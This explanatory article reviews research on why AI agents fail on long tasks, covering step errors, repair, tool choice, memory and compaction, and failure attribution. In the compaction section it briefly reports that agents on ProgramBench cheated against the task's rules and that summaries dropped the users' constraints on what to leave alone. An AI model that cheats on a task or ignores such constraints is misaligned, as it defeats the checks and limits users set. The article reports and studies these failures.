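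### A few hard steps can decide the outcome

Pushkin and Abbé studied a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, in which the player swaps two blocks of *n* pieces along a line. They gave AI models the winning strategy and asked for one move at a time, showing only the current position so that earlier mistakes in the text couldn't confuse them. The models made almost no errors on most moves. But on a few moves in the larger puzzles, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time, and the difficult moves varied by model.

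An average hides this problem. With 12 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes 168 moves. If a model gets one move right 40% of the time and never fails on the others, it solves the puzzle in 40% of attempts. But its average accuracy per move is 99.6%, and the simple formula predicts a 55% success rate from that average.

Taking a majority vote over several attempts can correct occasional errors but makes consistent ones more frequent. If wrong answers always agree, a vote among three attempts raises accuracy from 98% to 99.9% on a step the model gets right 98% of the time, but lowers it from 40% to 35% on a step it gets right 40% of the time, and more votes lower it further. In the 12-piece puzzle, voting raised o4-mini's success rate from zero to 16%. Pushkin and Abbé's method, which also had the model predict several moves ahead when its votes disagreed, raised it to 56%. Looking ahead can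 reveal that a move leads to a contradiction, which a model can't detect by considering one move at a time.

Pai and Xian found a similar pattern in the MD5 task. Seven of their longer runs skipped the same eight of the 64 rounds, and none of the successful runs did. Random errors would be very unlikely to affect the same eight rounds in seven runs.

Differences in difficulty between tasks also make it hard to tell whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that the risk of failure is constant for each minute the task would take a human. That would make an agent's 80% time horizon about a third of its 50% horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons that are a sixth to a quarter of the 50% ones. In 2026 Ord concluded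 from a new analysis that the risk instead declines as a task goes on.

The same data could come from tasks that each have a constant risk of failure per step. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its tasks and 95% on the other half. It would finish about 51% of 50-step tasks and 46% of 100-step tasks. The second 50 steps seem much safer than the first, but only because the agent has already failed at most of the hard tasks by then.

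*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's usual success curve can't rule out that the risk of failure rises during a task. Repeated runs of the same tasks are more informative because they show how much the tasks differ from one another. In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no clear evidence of declining risk for any model, and some evidence against a constant or declining risk for five leading models in an older set of results. That conclusion depends on several assumptions, including that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour.

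### Whether agents notice and repair their errors

The most detailed evidence on repair comes from software work. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs by seven models from 2025 in three harnesses. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. Success therefore depended heavily on repair, as the simple formula suggests.

In the failed runs, the error that decided the outcome typically came early, at a median of step 7 in runs with a median length of 27 steps. The agent had a median of one step to repair it, although some runs remained recoverable for more than ten. The first visible sign of trouble usually came later, at around step 16. In one run, a command to enter a project folder failed without any message, so the agent built a website in the wrong place and discovered the problem only when it tried to save the finished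 work.

Visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among runs with these signals, agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs, but did so before recovery became impossible in only 37% of the failed runs. This suggests that responding to signals matters a great deal, but a faster response might not have rescued the failed runs, because their errors may have been harder to understand or repair.

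Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs from older systems in which several agents cooperated. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model did the labelling, and the sample contained only failures, so these figures can't show how often such systems correct their errors overall.

Agents seem better at repairing errors that produce an explicit message. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a survival game, reports that most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but often missed details when there was no error message. Similarly, in the earlier experiment, small agents recovered much more easily from a clear error message than from an empty result.

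Whether an agent's errors are visible or silent, meaning they produce no error message, can matter as much as how often they occur. Suppose an agent makes errors on 2% of steps and repairs 95% of the visible ones but only 5% of the silent ones. It finishes 61% of 50-step jobs if half its errors are visible, but 48% if only a quarter are. A test in which every mistake produces an error message would therefore overestimate how well the agent works on jobs where some mistakes are silent.

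Developers can make repair easier by saving earlier states. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) saved the agent's text and its environment at regular points, so that the agent could go back and try again with what it had learned. This improved success across several models and harnesses. But it works only where the harness controls the environment, so an agent can restore a file but can't take back a payment or an email that someone has already read.

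*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer errors, but that the remaining errors lie deeper in their reasoning and are harder for the same model to find. If so, *p* would rise while *r* fell, and a test that measured only *p* would overstate the improvement.

### The same tasks with more tools

An agent with more tools has more ways to do a job, but also more ways to choose badly. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, built a benchmark called General AgentBench to measure the overall effect. They took 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks and ran ten models on them, first with only the tools for each task's own domain and then with the tools from every domain at once. The agent had to work out from the request which tools it needed. Each score is an average over three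 runs. (The study also varied the length of the runs and the number of attempts, but the comparison of tool sets doesn't depend on those experiments.)

The table shows the percentage scores of two of the models.

| Benchmark (number of tasks) | GPT-5, own domain's tools | GPT-5, all tools | Claude Sonnet 4.5, own domain's tools | Claude Sonnet 4.5, all tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, web search (124) | 45.0 | 27.4 | 16.2 | 23.1 |
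| WebVoyager, web browsing (65) | 76.4 | 61.5 | 45.0 | 56.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, code repair (50) | 40.0 | 36.0 | 55.0 | 54.0 |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line work (80) | 48.8 | 41.3 | 45.6 | 45.0 |
| MathHay, mathematics with long documents (75) | 64.0 | 64.0 | 32.0 | 36.0 |
| τ²-Bench, customer service (50) | 60.0 | 32.0 | 49.0 | 48.0 |
| MCP-Bench, work with many services (52) | 95.9 | 59.1 | 96.1 | 72.9 |
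| Published average | 60.9 | 47.1 | 48.4 | 45.0 |

GPT-5's average fell by almost 14 points, and its success at customer service nearly halved. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average barely changed when calculated the same way both times. The plain average of its seven scores fell from 48.4 to 48.0. The average of its four domains (search, coding, reasoning and tool use), which gives larger benchmarks more weight, fell from 45.1 to 45.0. The published averages show a larger fall of 3.4 points, from 48.4 to 45.0, apparently because the first is the plain average and the second is the domain average.

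Claude lost 23 points on MCP-Bench but gained 7 and 12 on the two web benchmarks, so the changes largely cancelled out. The researchers found that several models did better at search because they used tools from other domains. In one example, the agent had to find information about a language model on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. With only web search, it spent six turns refining its queries and found a superficial description. With all the tools available, it found a tool that searched the site directly, then another that returned the model's full details.

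Choosing tools is therefore a separate source of success and failure, since an agent with the right tool can still do worse because other tools are available. The benchmark also makes some bad choices hard to notice. If an agent uses a coding tool during a search task, the tool runs normally and returns a valid but irrelevant result. A bad choice can also look like a different problem later. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) describes a model that picks the wrong tool and then fills in inputs to suit it, so the final error seems to be in the inputs.

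The comparison doesn't show that having more tools to choose from was the only cause of the losses. Adding tools also adds their descriptions to the prompt, and a longer prompt can lower performance even if the agent never considers using the extra tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MathHay fell from 61.3 to 24.0, which might reflect the extra length, because the documents in those problems are already long. But GPT-5's score on MathHay didn't change. To separate the two explanations, researchers could replace the extra tools' descriptions with irrelevant text of the same length. They would also need to keep the instructions the same, since the agents in the all-tools setting received one common set of rules.

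The samples are too small for minor differences to mean much. GPT-5's four-point loss on SWE-bench Verified is two tasks out of 50, while its 28-point loss in customer service is 14 tasks and much harder to attribute to chance. Repeating each task three times reduces the noise from individual runs, but it doesn't show how the agent would do on a different set of tasks.

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents score far higher on several of the original benchmarks. Higher scores don't by themselves show that agents have become better at choosing among tools, because a model could improve by the same amount with either set of tools. Testing for that improvement would require running a current model on the same tasks with both sets.

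## What memory adds, and when it hurts

An agent's memory is whatever text the harness passes back to the model or lets it look up. More of it often helps, but it can also bury or distort a fact, or bring in a lesson from an earlier task that only looked similar.

### Four places to keep a fact

Suppose that at step 30 of the invoice job, the agent notices the 180-euro difference on invoice 1187 but hasn't found a credit note to explain it. It will need this information at step 100, when it writes the email.

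| Kind of memory | What it is | How the fact can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Current context | The text the model receives on each call, including the request and the steps so far | The fact is still there, but thousands of lines follow it and the model doesn't use it |
| Notes | A file the agent writes during the job and can open later | The agent writes "1187: credit note" without "possibly", or never opens the file again |
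| Compaction | A summary that replaces the earlier context | The summary says that the agent has checked 30 invoices and omits the open question |
| Records between tasks | Lessons or past runs that the harness saves for later jobs | Last month this supplier did issue a credit note, so the agent dismisses the difference |

One kind can make up for another. Compaction leaves files alone, so an agent with good notes can recover from a bad summary.

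### When an agent has to remember

Suppose a robot is in one of two rooms with identical control panels. The left lever opens the exit in the first room, and the right lever opens it in the second. A light in the corridor outside is blue for the first room and green for the second, but the robot can't see it from the panel. If the robot acts only on what it sees at the panel, it has to pull the left lever with the same probability, *q*, in both rooms. Its success rate is then *q* in the first room and 1 − *q* in the second, so it can't beat 50% in both. To do better, it has to remember the color of the light.

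Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a general version of this. If two domains look the same at some point but need different actions there, an agent that does well in both must hold different memories at that point. Let Λ₁ and Λ₂ be the probability distributions of the agent's memory when it reaches the lookalike point in each domain. Then

*TV(Λ₁, Λ₂) ≥ 1 − η₁ − η₂*, where *ηᵢ = ε / (ρ γ^tᵢ Δ)*

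*TV* is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The agent's expected reward is within *ε* of the best possible, *ρ* is the minimum probability that a good agent reaches the lookalike point, and *Δ* is how much better the right actions are than the wrong ones. The factor *γ^tᵢ* discounts rewards that come *tᵢ* steps later.

Suppose escaping is worth 1, the robot always reaches the panel, and discounting is negligible. A robot that escapes 90% of the time in both rooms has *ε* = 0.1, so the distance between its two memory distributions must be at least 0.8. Someone who saw only the robot's memory could then guess the room correctly at least 90% of the time. A robot that flips a coin has *ε* = 0.5, and the bound falls to zero because this requires no memory.

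The proof follows the same reasoning as the example. The robot pulls the left lever with probability at least 1 − *η₁* in the first room and at most *η₂* in the second. The panels look the same, so only the robot's memory can account for the difference. Its memory must therefore differ between the rooms by at least as much as its behaviour does.

The theorem assumes that the domain stays the same throughout an episode, that nobody tells the agent which one it is in, and that the agent can see everything else that matters. It also requires that every near-optimal agent reach the lookalike point with probability at least *ρ* in both domains, and that all the good actions in one domain be bad in the other. If a third lever opened both exits, the robot would not need to remember the light. The theorem doesn't show how to obtain the memory, and without a light in the corridor the robot would have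 nothing useful to remember.

Yamin and colleagues tested the idea with small neural networks in a maze where a corridor leads to a fork. They swapped the up and down controls in half the episodes. A network given only its position and goal succeeded 19% of the time, worse than guessing, because it often hesitated at the fork until time ran out. Also giving the network its last three steps raised this to 88%, because it could try one direction and see which way it moved.

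In the same experiment, memory also seemed to do some harm. When both networks received as input whether the controls were swapped, the network without memory succeeded every time, but the one with built-in memory succeeded only 78% of the time. With eight training runs each, this may only mean that the network with memory was harder to train.

### When a longer history stops helping

Keeping the whole history would satisfy the theorem, and GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when its harness kept more of its earlier work. But a model also has to find and use the relevant part of a long history.

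Li and colleagues tested this on General AgentBench by varying the context budget, the amount of text an agent had to accumulate before finishing. If an agent tried to stop early, the harness prompted it to keep working. Most of these older agents improved at first, then levelled off or got worse, and some got worse from the start.

To locate the plateau, the researchers compared each budget with the next on the same tasks. They calculated *C_k*, a lower confidence bound on the gain from budget *k* to budget *k* + 1, and defined the plateau as the budget reached by the last significant gain:

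*k\* = max{k : C_k > 0} + 1*

On search tasks, Qwen3-235B was tested with budgets of 64,000, 80,000, 96,000, 112,000 and 128,000 tokens. The first three increases produced significant gains. For the fourth, the lower bound on the gain was −0.045, so the plateau was 112,000 tokens. The negative bound means that the researchers couldn't establish a gain, but it doesn't show that the extra history did harm.

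The evidence of harm is that agents solved some tasks with a small budget but failed them with a larger one. Li and colleagues think the growing history interfered with earlier correct answers, but they acknowledge that chance also played a part because each budget was a separate run. Asking an agent to continue after it has finished might also lead it to abandon a correct answer, whatever the length of its history. Having the agent summarise its progress before each turn did not remove the plateau. The researchers did not test methods that shorten the history, so their results don't show whether these would help.

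### What compaction loses

Harnesses now routinely compact the context, often well before it is full, according to *Slipstream* (2026). The timing can cause problems. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a harness that waits until the context is nearly full leaves old mistakes there for many steps, while one that compacts at fixed intervals may do so in the middle of a subtask.

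*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage on 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. The researchers stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and had one of 12 models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The original agent then continued from the summary, with only as many actions as the successful run had needed from that point. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12.

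Later compaction hurt search but not coding. The last two columns show runs without a summary, where the agent started with either the files as they were at the interruption or the original files.

| Point of compaction | Search, with summary (%) | Coding, with summary (%) | Coding, current files only (%) | Coding, original files only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 48.5 |
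| 50% | 42.6 | 72.7 | 58.1 | 35.5 |
| 75% | 34.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 | 15.6 |

A coding agent can recover much of what a summary omits because its progress is mostly in the files it has changed, whereas a search agent's evidence exists only in its context. Three quarters of the way through a coding task, the current files alone added 56 points and the summary added another 14, but the summary added nothing at the earliest stage measured.

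Some summaries omitted critical facts, and the agent was then 18 points more likely to repeat work it had already done. Others presented a tentative conclusion as settled, which was more common in runs where the agent stopped too early. In the invoice job, the first kind of error would make the agent return to invoice 1187, and the second would make it leave the invoice out of the email.

The 56.7% probably overstates the loss in ordinary use, because the agents had no spare actions to recover with. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found much less damage on long research and programming tasks. They varied how much context triggered compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed, even though GPT-5.4 compacted at least 15 times per run at 160,000 tokens. The older GPT-5.3-Codex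 fell from about 60% to 38% on PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce research papers. The study used only a few tasks from each benchmark. The agents again kept most of their progress in files.

Compaction also dropped some of the user's rules, and these losses weren't reflected in the scores. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from scratch, the instructions contain three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, even though the harness had asked for summaries that kept the user's constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7 of the three rules per summary, compared with 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. The missing rules don't explain how the cheating started, because in these runs it began before the first compaction.

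Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A summary of the invoice job would therefore be more likely to keep "list the discrepancies" than "don't contact the suppliers", and a checker that reads only the list would not detect whether the agent had contacted them.

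A harness can prevent some of this by keeping the original request word for word, as Chen and colleagues did, but that wouldn't preserve an instruction the user adds halfway through.

### Practice that helped one model and hurt another

Relevant experience can also lower an agent's score. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) gave agents 106 text mazes with hidden maps. In one condition, each agent went straight to the target maze. In the other, it first played seven tutorial mazes with open maps and kept its conversation and files. Agents scored higher for solving the target maze in fewer actions.

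Rodionov tested two versions of the agent. The "report" version was instructed to stop and report when it ran into difficulty, and a script then told it to continue. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Model and reasoning effort | Basic, no tutorials | Basic, after tutorials | Report, no tutorials | Report, after tutorials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 50.9 | 46.7 | 51.6 | 49.2 |
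| GPT-5.5, extra high | 63.3 | 58.4 | 66.7 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 60.4 | 62.6 | 63.3 | 65.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 69.4 | 68.0 | 71.9 | 73.3 |

The tutorials lowered GPT-5.5's scores by 2 to 9 points in all four comparisons. They raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores by a little over 2 points at extra-high effort and had mixed effects at maximum effort. Each score averages only two or three runs through the set, so the consistent drop for GPT-5.5 is more convincing than any of the small gains for Sol.

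The cause is unclear. GPT-5.5 may have learned habits that work only with an open map, or the tutorials may have filled its context. A control group given an equal amount of irrelevant text would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Lessons that helped in new scenes

Stored experience was much more useful when agents reduced it to short lessons. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated two-armed robot using camera images. The paper's method, SimplEvo, gives the model two text memories for each task. After watching one demonstration, the model writes the first memory, which lists the task's stages and describes the finished result. It then practises on up to 15 training scenes and rewrites the second memory, a file of at most 32 kilobytes, after each one. Neither memory changes during testing.

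On the 510 test scenes of EBench, the second file raised the success rate from 46.7% to 81.7%. Seven of the 26 tasks used the same layout in training and testing, so remembered positions could have helped on those tasks. Results on new layouts are better evidence that the file contains general lessons. On 15 tasks that tested both new and previously seen layouts, the file raised success from 63.1% to 87.5% on new layouts and from 73.8% to 83.1% on those seen in training.

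The lessons covered the order of steps, how to tell that a stage was complete, and how to recover from a mistake. The file also contained coordinates, but the instructions told the model to treat them as evidence about one scene. In the median episode, only 11% of the positions the robot moved to were within a centimetre of a stored one.

Other models could use the file too. It raised the success rate of Gemini 3.8 Flash from 23.8% to 53.8%, and of the much weaker DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 0.8% to 13.1%. DeepSeek often failed to close the gripper tightly when lifting. GPT-6 Astra almost always closed it fully, so it had never written down the need to do so.

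A lesson is useful only if the agent can act on it. When GPT-6 Astra handed the robot's movements to a separately trained network, a memory file raised the success rate on four precise tasks from 22.5% to only 25.0%. When the model controlled the robot directly, the memory file raised it from 15.0% to 47.5%. Each figure comes from 40 episodes.

*MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explicitly separates details from general lessons. Several agents each keep a local memory of their own environments and contribute to a shared one. For example, the location of a kettle stays local, while "fill it, then heat it" can become a shared procedure. Before sharing a lesson, the system counts the episodes that support and contradict it and calculates a cautious lower estimate of how often it holds. With the researchers' settings, one supporting episode gives an estimate of 0.27, which is below the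 sharing threshold of 0.35, while two with no contradicting episodes give 0.42, which is above it.

The system was tested on household tasks in a text-based simulator, using the 2025 model Qwen3-32B. In unfamiliar layouts, agents succeeded 89.6% of the time with only local memory, 97.1% with only shared memory, and 97.9% with both. Adding a fixed set of five local and five shared records at every step, without checking that they suited the situation, lowered success by 16 points compared with the full system.

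### What separates useful lessons from misleading ones

A saved procedure can do more harm than a remembered detail of one place, although these results might suggest that procedures and completion checks carry over while such details mislead. *STRATA* (2026) describes an agent called Hermes, which saved concrete procedures and reused them in a simulated science laboratory. On one family of tasks, it retrieved a procedure for a goal that sounded similar to the current one but was its opposite, and followed it exactly. It scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, on a task that an agent without memory solved. A test of recall alone, such as LongMemEval, would not reveal this failure.

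Memories of how to check work can also mislead agents. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) examined coding tasks that agents solved without memories from other domains but failed with them. Some of the agents had relied on a remembered check and missed what the new task required.

A better explanation is that a lesson carries over when whatever made it correct is still true. In the new scenes in SimplEvo and MemCo, mainly the objects' locations changed. The steps of each task still worked, so agents could safely reuse procedures but not coordinates. In the OpenAgent experiment, the tools' required order changed, so the procedure the agents had learned misled them. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) concludes from earlier research that a memory can be relevant and have worked before, yet still be useless for the current task.

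The theorem suggests that a record should include the conditions under which its lesson worked, so that the agent can check whether they still hold. Hermes treated two situations that needed opposite actions as the same because its record didn't distinguish between them. MemCo discards records whose conditions conflict with the current situation. *STRATA* instead links procedures for opposing goals, so that retrieving one also brings up a warning. Adding these links by hand raised the score in the science laboratory from 78.7 to 89.8, and generating them by rule raised it to 96.7, though the model didn't always act on the warning.

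Choosing the right conditions in advance is harder. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) lists as an open question how to identify which memories generalise. Researchers could test this directly by saving the same experience once as concrete steps and once as general advice, then changing the layout in some test environments and the correct procedure in others.

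## Finding which part of an agent failed

If an agent leaves invoice 1187 out of its email, its developer could improve the agent's notes, give it a better document reader or switch to another model. The right fix depends on which part failed, and the two common kinds of test may not show that, even together. A component test measures one ability by itself, not how well the agent uses it alongside the others. An end-to-end test measures the abilities in combination, but its score doesn't show what went wrong.

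Component tests seldom isolate an ability completely. Each run of an end-to-end test produces a transcript that people can read, as well as a score. Sometimes it also leaves an environment in which they can run the agent again with one thing changed.

### What component tests measure

PlanBench tests planning. In a simple item, block A sits on block B, block C is on the table, and the goal is to put B on C. The model has to write the whole plan in advance: lift A off B, put A down, pick up B, place it on C. A program then checks whether the plan works.

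The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard tests tool use. In its simpler items, the model might get a description of a weather tool and a request for tomorrow's weather in Oslo in Celsius, and it has to output a call with the right name and inputs. LongMemEval tests recall over long histories of conversations between a user and an assistant. If the user mentions living in Lyon and, many conversations later, moving to Nantes, a model asked where the user lives has to answer Nantes.

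Each of these items measures more than one ability. The question about Nantes also requires the model to work out which statement is newer. PlanBench scores partly measure reading, as GPT-5's results on the disguised puzzles showed.

A bigger problem is that the items leave out how an agent's abilities interact. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes memory, tool use and planning as "tightly coupled" in working agents. An agent's plan determines when it consults its memory, tool results become new memories, and those memories may change the plan. LongMemEval gives the model a question about the past, but in the invoice job the agent has to think to check, without being asked, whether it ever found the credit note.

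Good component scores do guarantee something about the whole job, but only under strict conditions. Suppose a job needs one plan, one tool call and one act of recall, and an agent gets each right 95% of the time in exactly the situations that the job produces. However its failures overlap, it completes at least 85% of such jobs. In general, if *pᵢ* is the success rate for ability *i*,

*P(job) ≥ 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)*

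If an agent with those component scores completes only 20% of real jobs, either the jobs use each ability many times or they produce harder situations than the tests do, but the scores don't show which.

There is little direct evidence on how well component scores predict success on whole tasks. After training in the simulated retailer Corecraft, GLM 4.6 improved far more on whole customer-support tasks than on tests of simple and parallel tool calls. Much of the improvement apparently came from something the tool-call tests don't measure, though scores on those tests may also have had less room to rise.

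*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent's runs ended normally with a result that a checker could read, whether or not the result was correct. Agents that did this more often did not always score higher. On ClawMark, a set of 100 multi-day workflows, the model Kimi K2.7 ended every run properly in the Codex CLI harness and scored 12 out of 100, while in the DeepAgents harness it ended only 53% of its runs properly and scored 59.

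### Reading the transcript of a failed run

A transcript contains the model's outputs, its tool calls and their results, so a person or another model can search it for the step where the run went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave it a formal definition. Let *Z(τ)* be 1 if run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action at step *t* with a correct one, leave everything before it unchanged, and assume that every later action is correct too. Step *t* is a decisive error if this turns failure into success:

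*Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0*

If several steps qualify, the earliest is the answer.

To test how well models can find that step, the researchers built Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from systems of cooperating agents. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. OpenAI's GPT-4o named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases with the best method for that task, but the exact step in only 14.2%. Random guessing would have found the step about 12% of the time.

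Later studies used better models and fuller records. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the diagnosing model each agent's inputs as well as its outputs, along with the system's configuration, which raised step accuracy from 17% to 30%. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and coding runs averaging 120.

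| Failed runs | Date | Agreement among people on the step | Exact step named by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (Zhang and colleagues) | May 2025 | Unsure about 15–30% of labels | 14% |
| Question answering and coding (Chen and colleagues) | April 2026 | 0.64 | 30% |
| Customer service (Qi and colleagues) | August 2026 | 0.91 | 42–53% |
| Long coding tasks (Qi and colleagues) | August 2026 | 0.67 | 7–17% |

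The agreement figures come from two slightly different formulas, but in both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The figure for coding somewhat overstates agreement because it covers only the 92% of runs on which at least two of three annotators chose the same step. People agree well on short service conversations and less well on long coding runs. Models also do better on the service conversations than on the coding runs, but much worse than people on both, although 17% is far better than guessing among 120 steps. Qi and colleagues' method, which tracks whether the agent later repaired each error, reached 24% on the coding runs.

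Models also disagree with one another. In *ReCast* (2026), three models from different companies looked for the root cause in each of 1,496 failed runs. All three chose the same step in 51% of the runs, two agreed in another 23%, and people had to review the remaining 26%.

Diagnoses totaled over many runs are more dependable than single ones. In Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o usually misidentified the step where a run went wrong, but every method identified the agent that was most often at fault in the one hand-built system. That may be enough for a developer to decide what to improve first.

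Even careful human labelers can miss a failure that occurs outside the agents. Wang and colleagues searched the Who&When transcripts for error messages and found that in 26 of the 58 runs by the hand-built system, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The labelers blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25, usually the web-browsing agent. Those agents may have made mistakes earlier, but improving them would not have prevented the crashes.

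### Why the first error and the decisive error can differ

Suppose the invoice agent misreads a total at step 12 and corrects it at step 40. At step 55 it assumes, without looking, that a credit note explains the difference on invoice 1187. A second agent, whose job is to check every explanation against the documents, approves this explanation at step 90, and the email goes out without mentioning the discrepancy.

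The first error is at step 12, but it had no effect on the email. Taken literally, Zhang and colleagues' definition still makes it the decisive error, because the run would succeed if the agent got that step and everything after it right. Annotators therefore need a further rule. Qi and colleagues told theirs to ignore mistakes that the agent later repaired, which makes step 55 the decisive error. Chen and colleagues blame a checker that misses an error it was responsible for catching, so under their rule the decisive error is at step 90. All three answers describe the run accurately, but they suggest different repairs.

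Agents repair many of their own errors, even in runs that fail. Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs and found 7.6 per run on average. Of the 331 errors that were not decisive, the agents later repaired 62%. Another 31% persisted to the end, and 7% stayed uncorrected but affected nothing.

Wang and colleagues had a model find the earliest error that led to the failure in each of 88 Who&When runs. It chose the same step as the human label in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. When it chose an earlier step, the agents' plan or list of facts usually already contained a wrong assumption, which the agents acted on at the labelled step. In most of the runs where it chose a later step, the agents had repaired the labelled mistake and failed because of another. No person checked the model's annotations as a whole, so the counts are approximate.

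The choice of tasks also affects where decisive errors appear. Wang and colleagues found that the failure began about a fifth of the way through a typical run. Qi and colleagues often found the decisive error in the middle or later, which they attribute to agents spending the early steps gathering information from the customer or the code.

### Running a failure again with one thing changed

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished transcript. They propose restoring the agent and its environment to a point partway through the run, changing only the suspected cause, and letting the agent continue.

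A fault that stands out in an agent's transcripts may explain little of its poor performance, as Kimi K2.7's results on ClawMark show. In 40.5% of its runs in the Pi CLI harness, the model stated a next action in its reasoning, but its reply contained neither an action nor any text. This never happened in the two harnesses where Kimi scored well. But within Pi CLI, the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others, so fixing the fault would probably have helped very little.

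Interventions can also reveal an ability that is not visible in the transcript. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The rate at which models openly corrected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. The models could recognise the error, so a lack of knowledge does not fully explain why they failed to correct it in their own reasoning.

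A rerun needs a control, because an agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck. Qi and colleagues reran failed tasks with their method's diagnosis added to the agent's instructions, and average success over three sets of tasks rose from 78% to 89%. With general self-reflection instead, it rose to 85%. They didn't include a plain second attempt, so part of each gain may have come from trying again.

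Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built such a control into their scoring. Their agents work in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where, for example, a customer's compensation may depend on a recent memo that the agent has to find. A second model reads the failed run and proposes one replacement action *a′* at one step *t*. The researchers restore the state before that step, apply the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. They do the same with the agent's original action, *aₜ*. If *S* is the share of continuations that succeed, the score is

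*repair = S(t, a′) − S(t, aₜ)*

If the agent succeeds in four of five continuations after the replacement and one of five after its original action, the diagnosis scores 60 points. The replacement can't include written advice, so the diagnosing model can't pass on a full solution.

Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models, with 51.3 points on 62 failures averaging 66 steps. The differences between models were too small to rank them reliably, and there were five failures that no model could repair. Canale and Soulis selected only persistent failures by small models, in which repeating the original action rarely helped, so the results are less informative about occasional failures.

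This score doesn't depend on a human label, and always choosing the last step doesn't work as well as it does on some older tests. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that this shortcut is correct 67–96% of the time on existing collections. When they forced a strong model to intervene at the last step of each run, its score fell by 17.1 points.

But the step where a repair works isn't necessarily where the failure began. If an agent should have read the compensation policy at step 5, making it read the policy at step 50, just before the refund, may also rescue the run. That helps a developer who wants to add a safeguard, but it doesn't show why the agent skipped the policy earlier. For the related problem of two steps that cause a failure only in combination, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides the responsibility between them. Its method has so far been validated only on artificial cases with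 known answers.

It is easy to miss part of the earlier state when restoring it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then continued each from several identical copies. The copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position of the environment's random-number generator, and adding it removed every difference. The final outcomes were the same throughout, and the test involved no model, so the effect on real diagnoses is unknown.

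Some errors also have effects that editing the agent's history can't undo. If the invoice agent has already sent its email, removing the mistake from the transcript leaves a history that no longer matches the world.

### Replacing one part of the harness

Researchers can also change one part of the software for every run and measure how much that part matters on average, without having to explain any single failure. Rodionov did this with EnvTraverse, a framework that connects the same agent to different environments.

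The basic and "report" versions of the agent, which also played the text mazes, differ in only one line. In the "report" version, Rodionov replaced "Continue working until you have completed your task" with an instruction to stop and report any problem or uncertainty. A script answered each report by reminding the agent of its goal, but gave no advice about the task.

In another version, Rodionov kept the new instruction and had a script restart the level when an ARC-AGI-3 game ended in failure, instead of leaving that decision to the agent. The last column of the table shows a specialised agent, which also sorted its observations by level and attempt and had to keep a written account of how each game worked. The scores are averages over the 25 public games.

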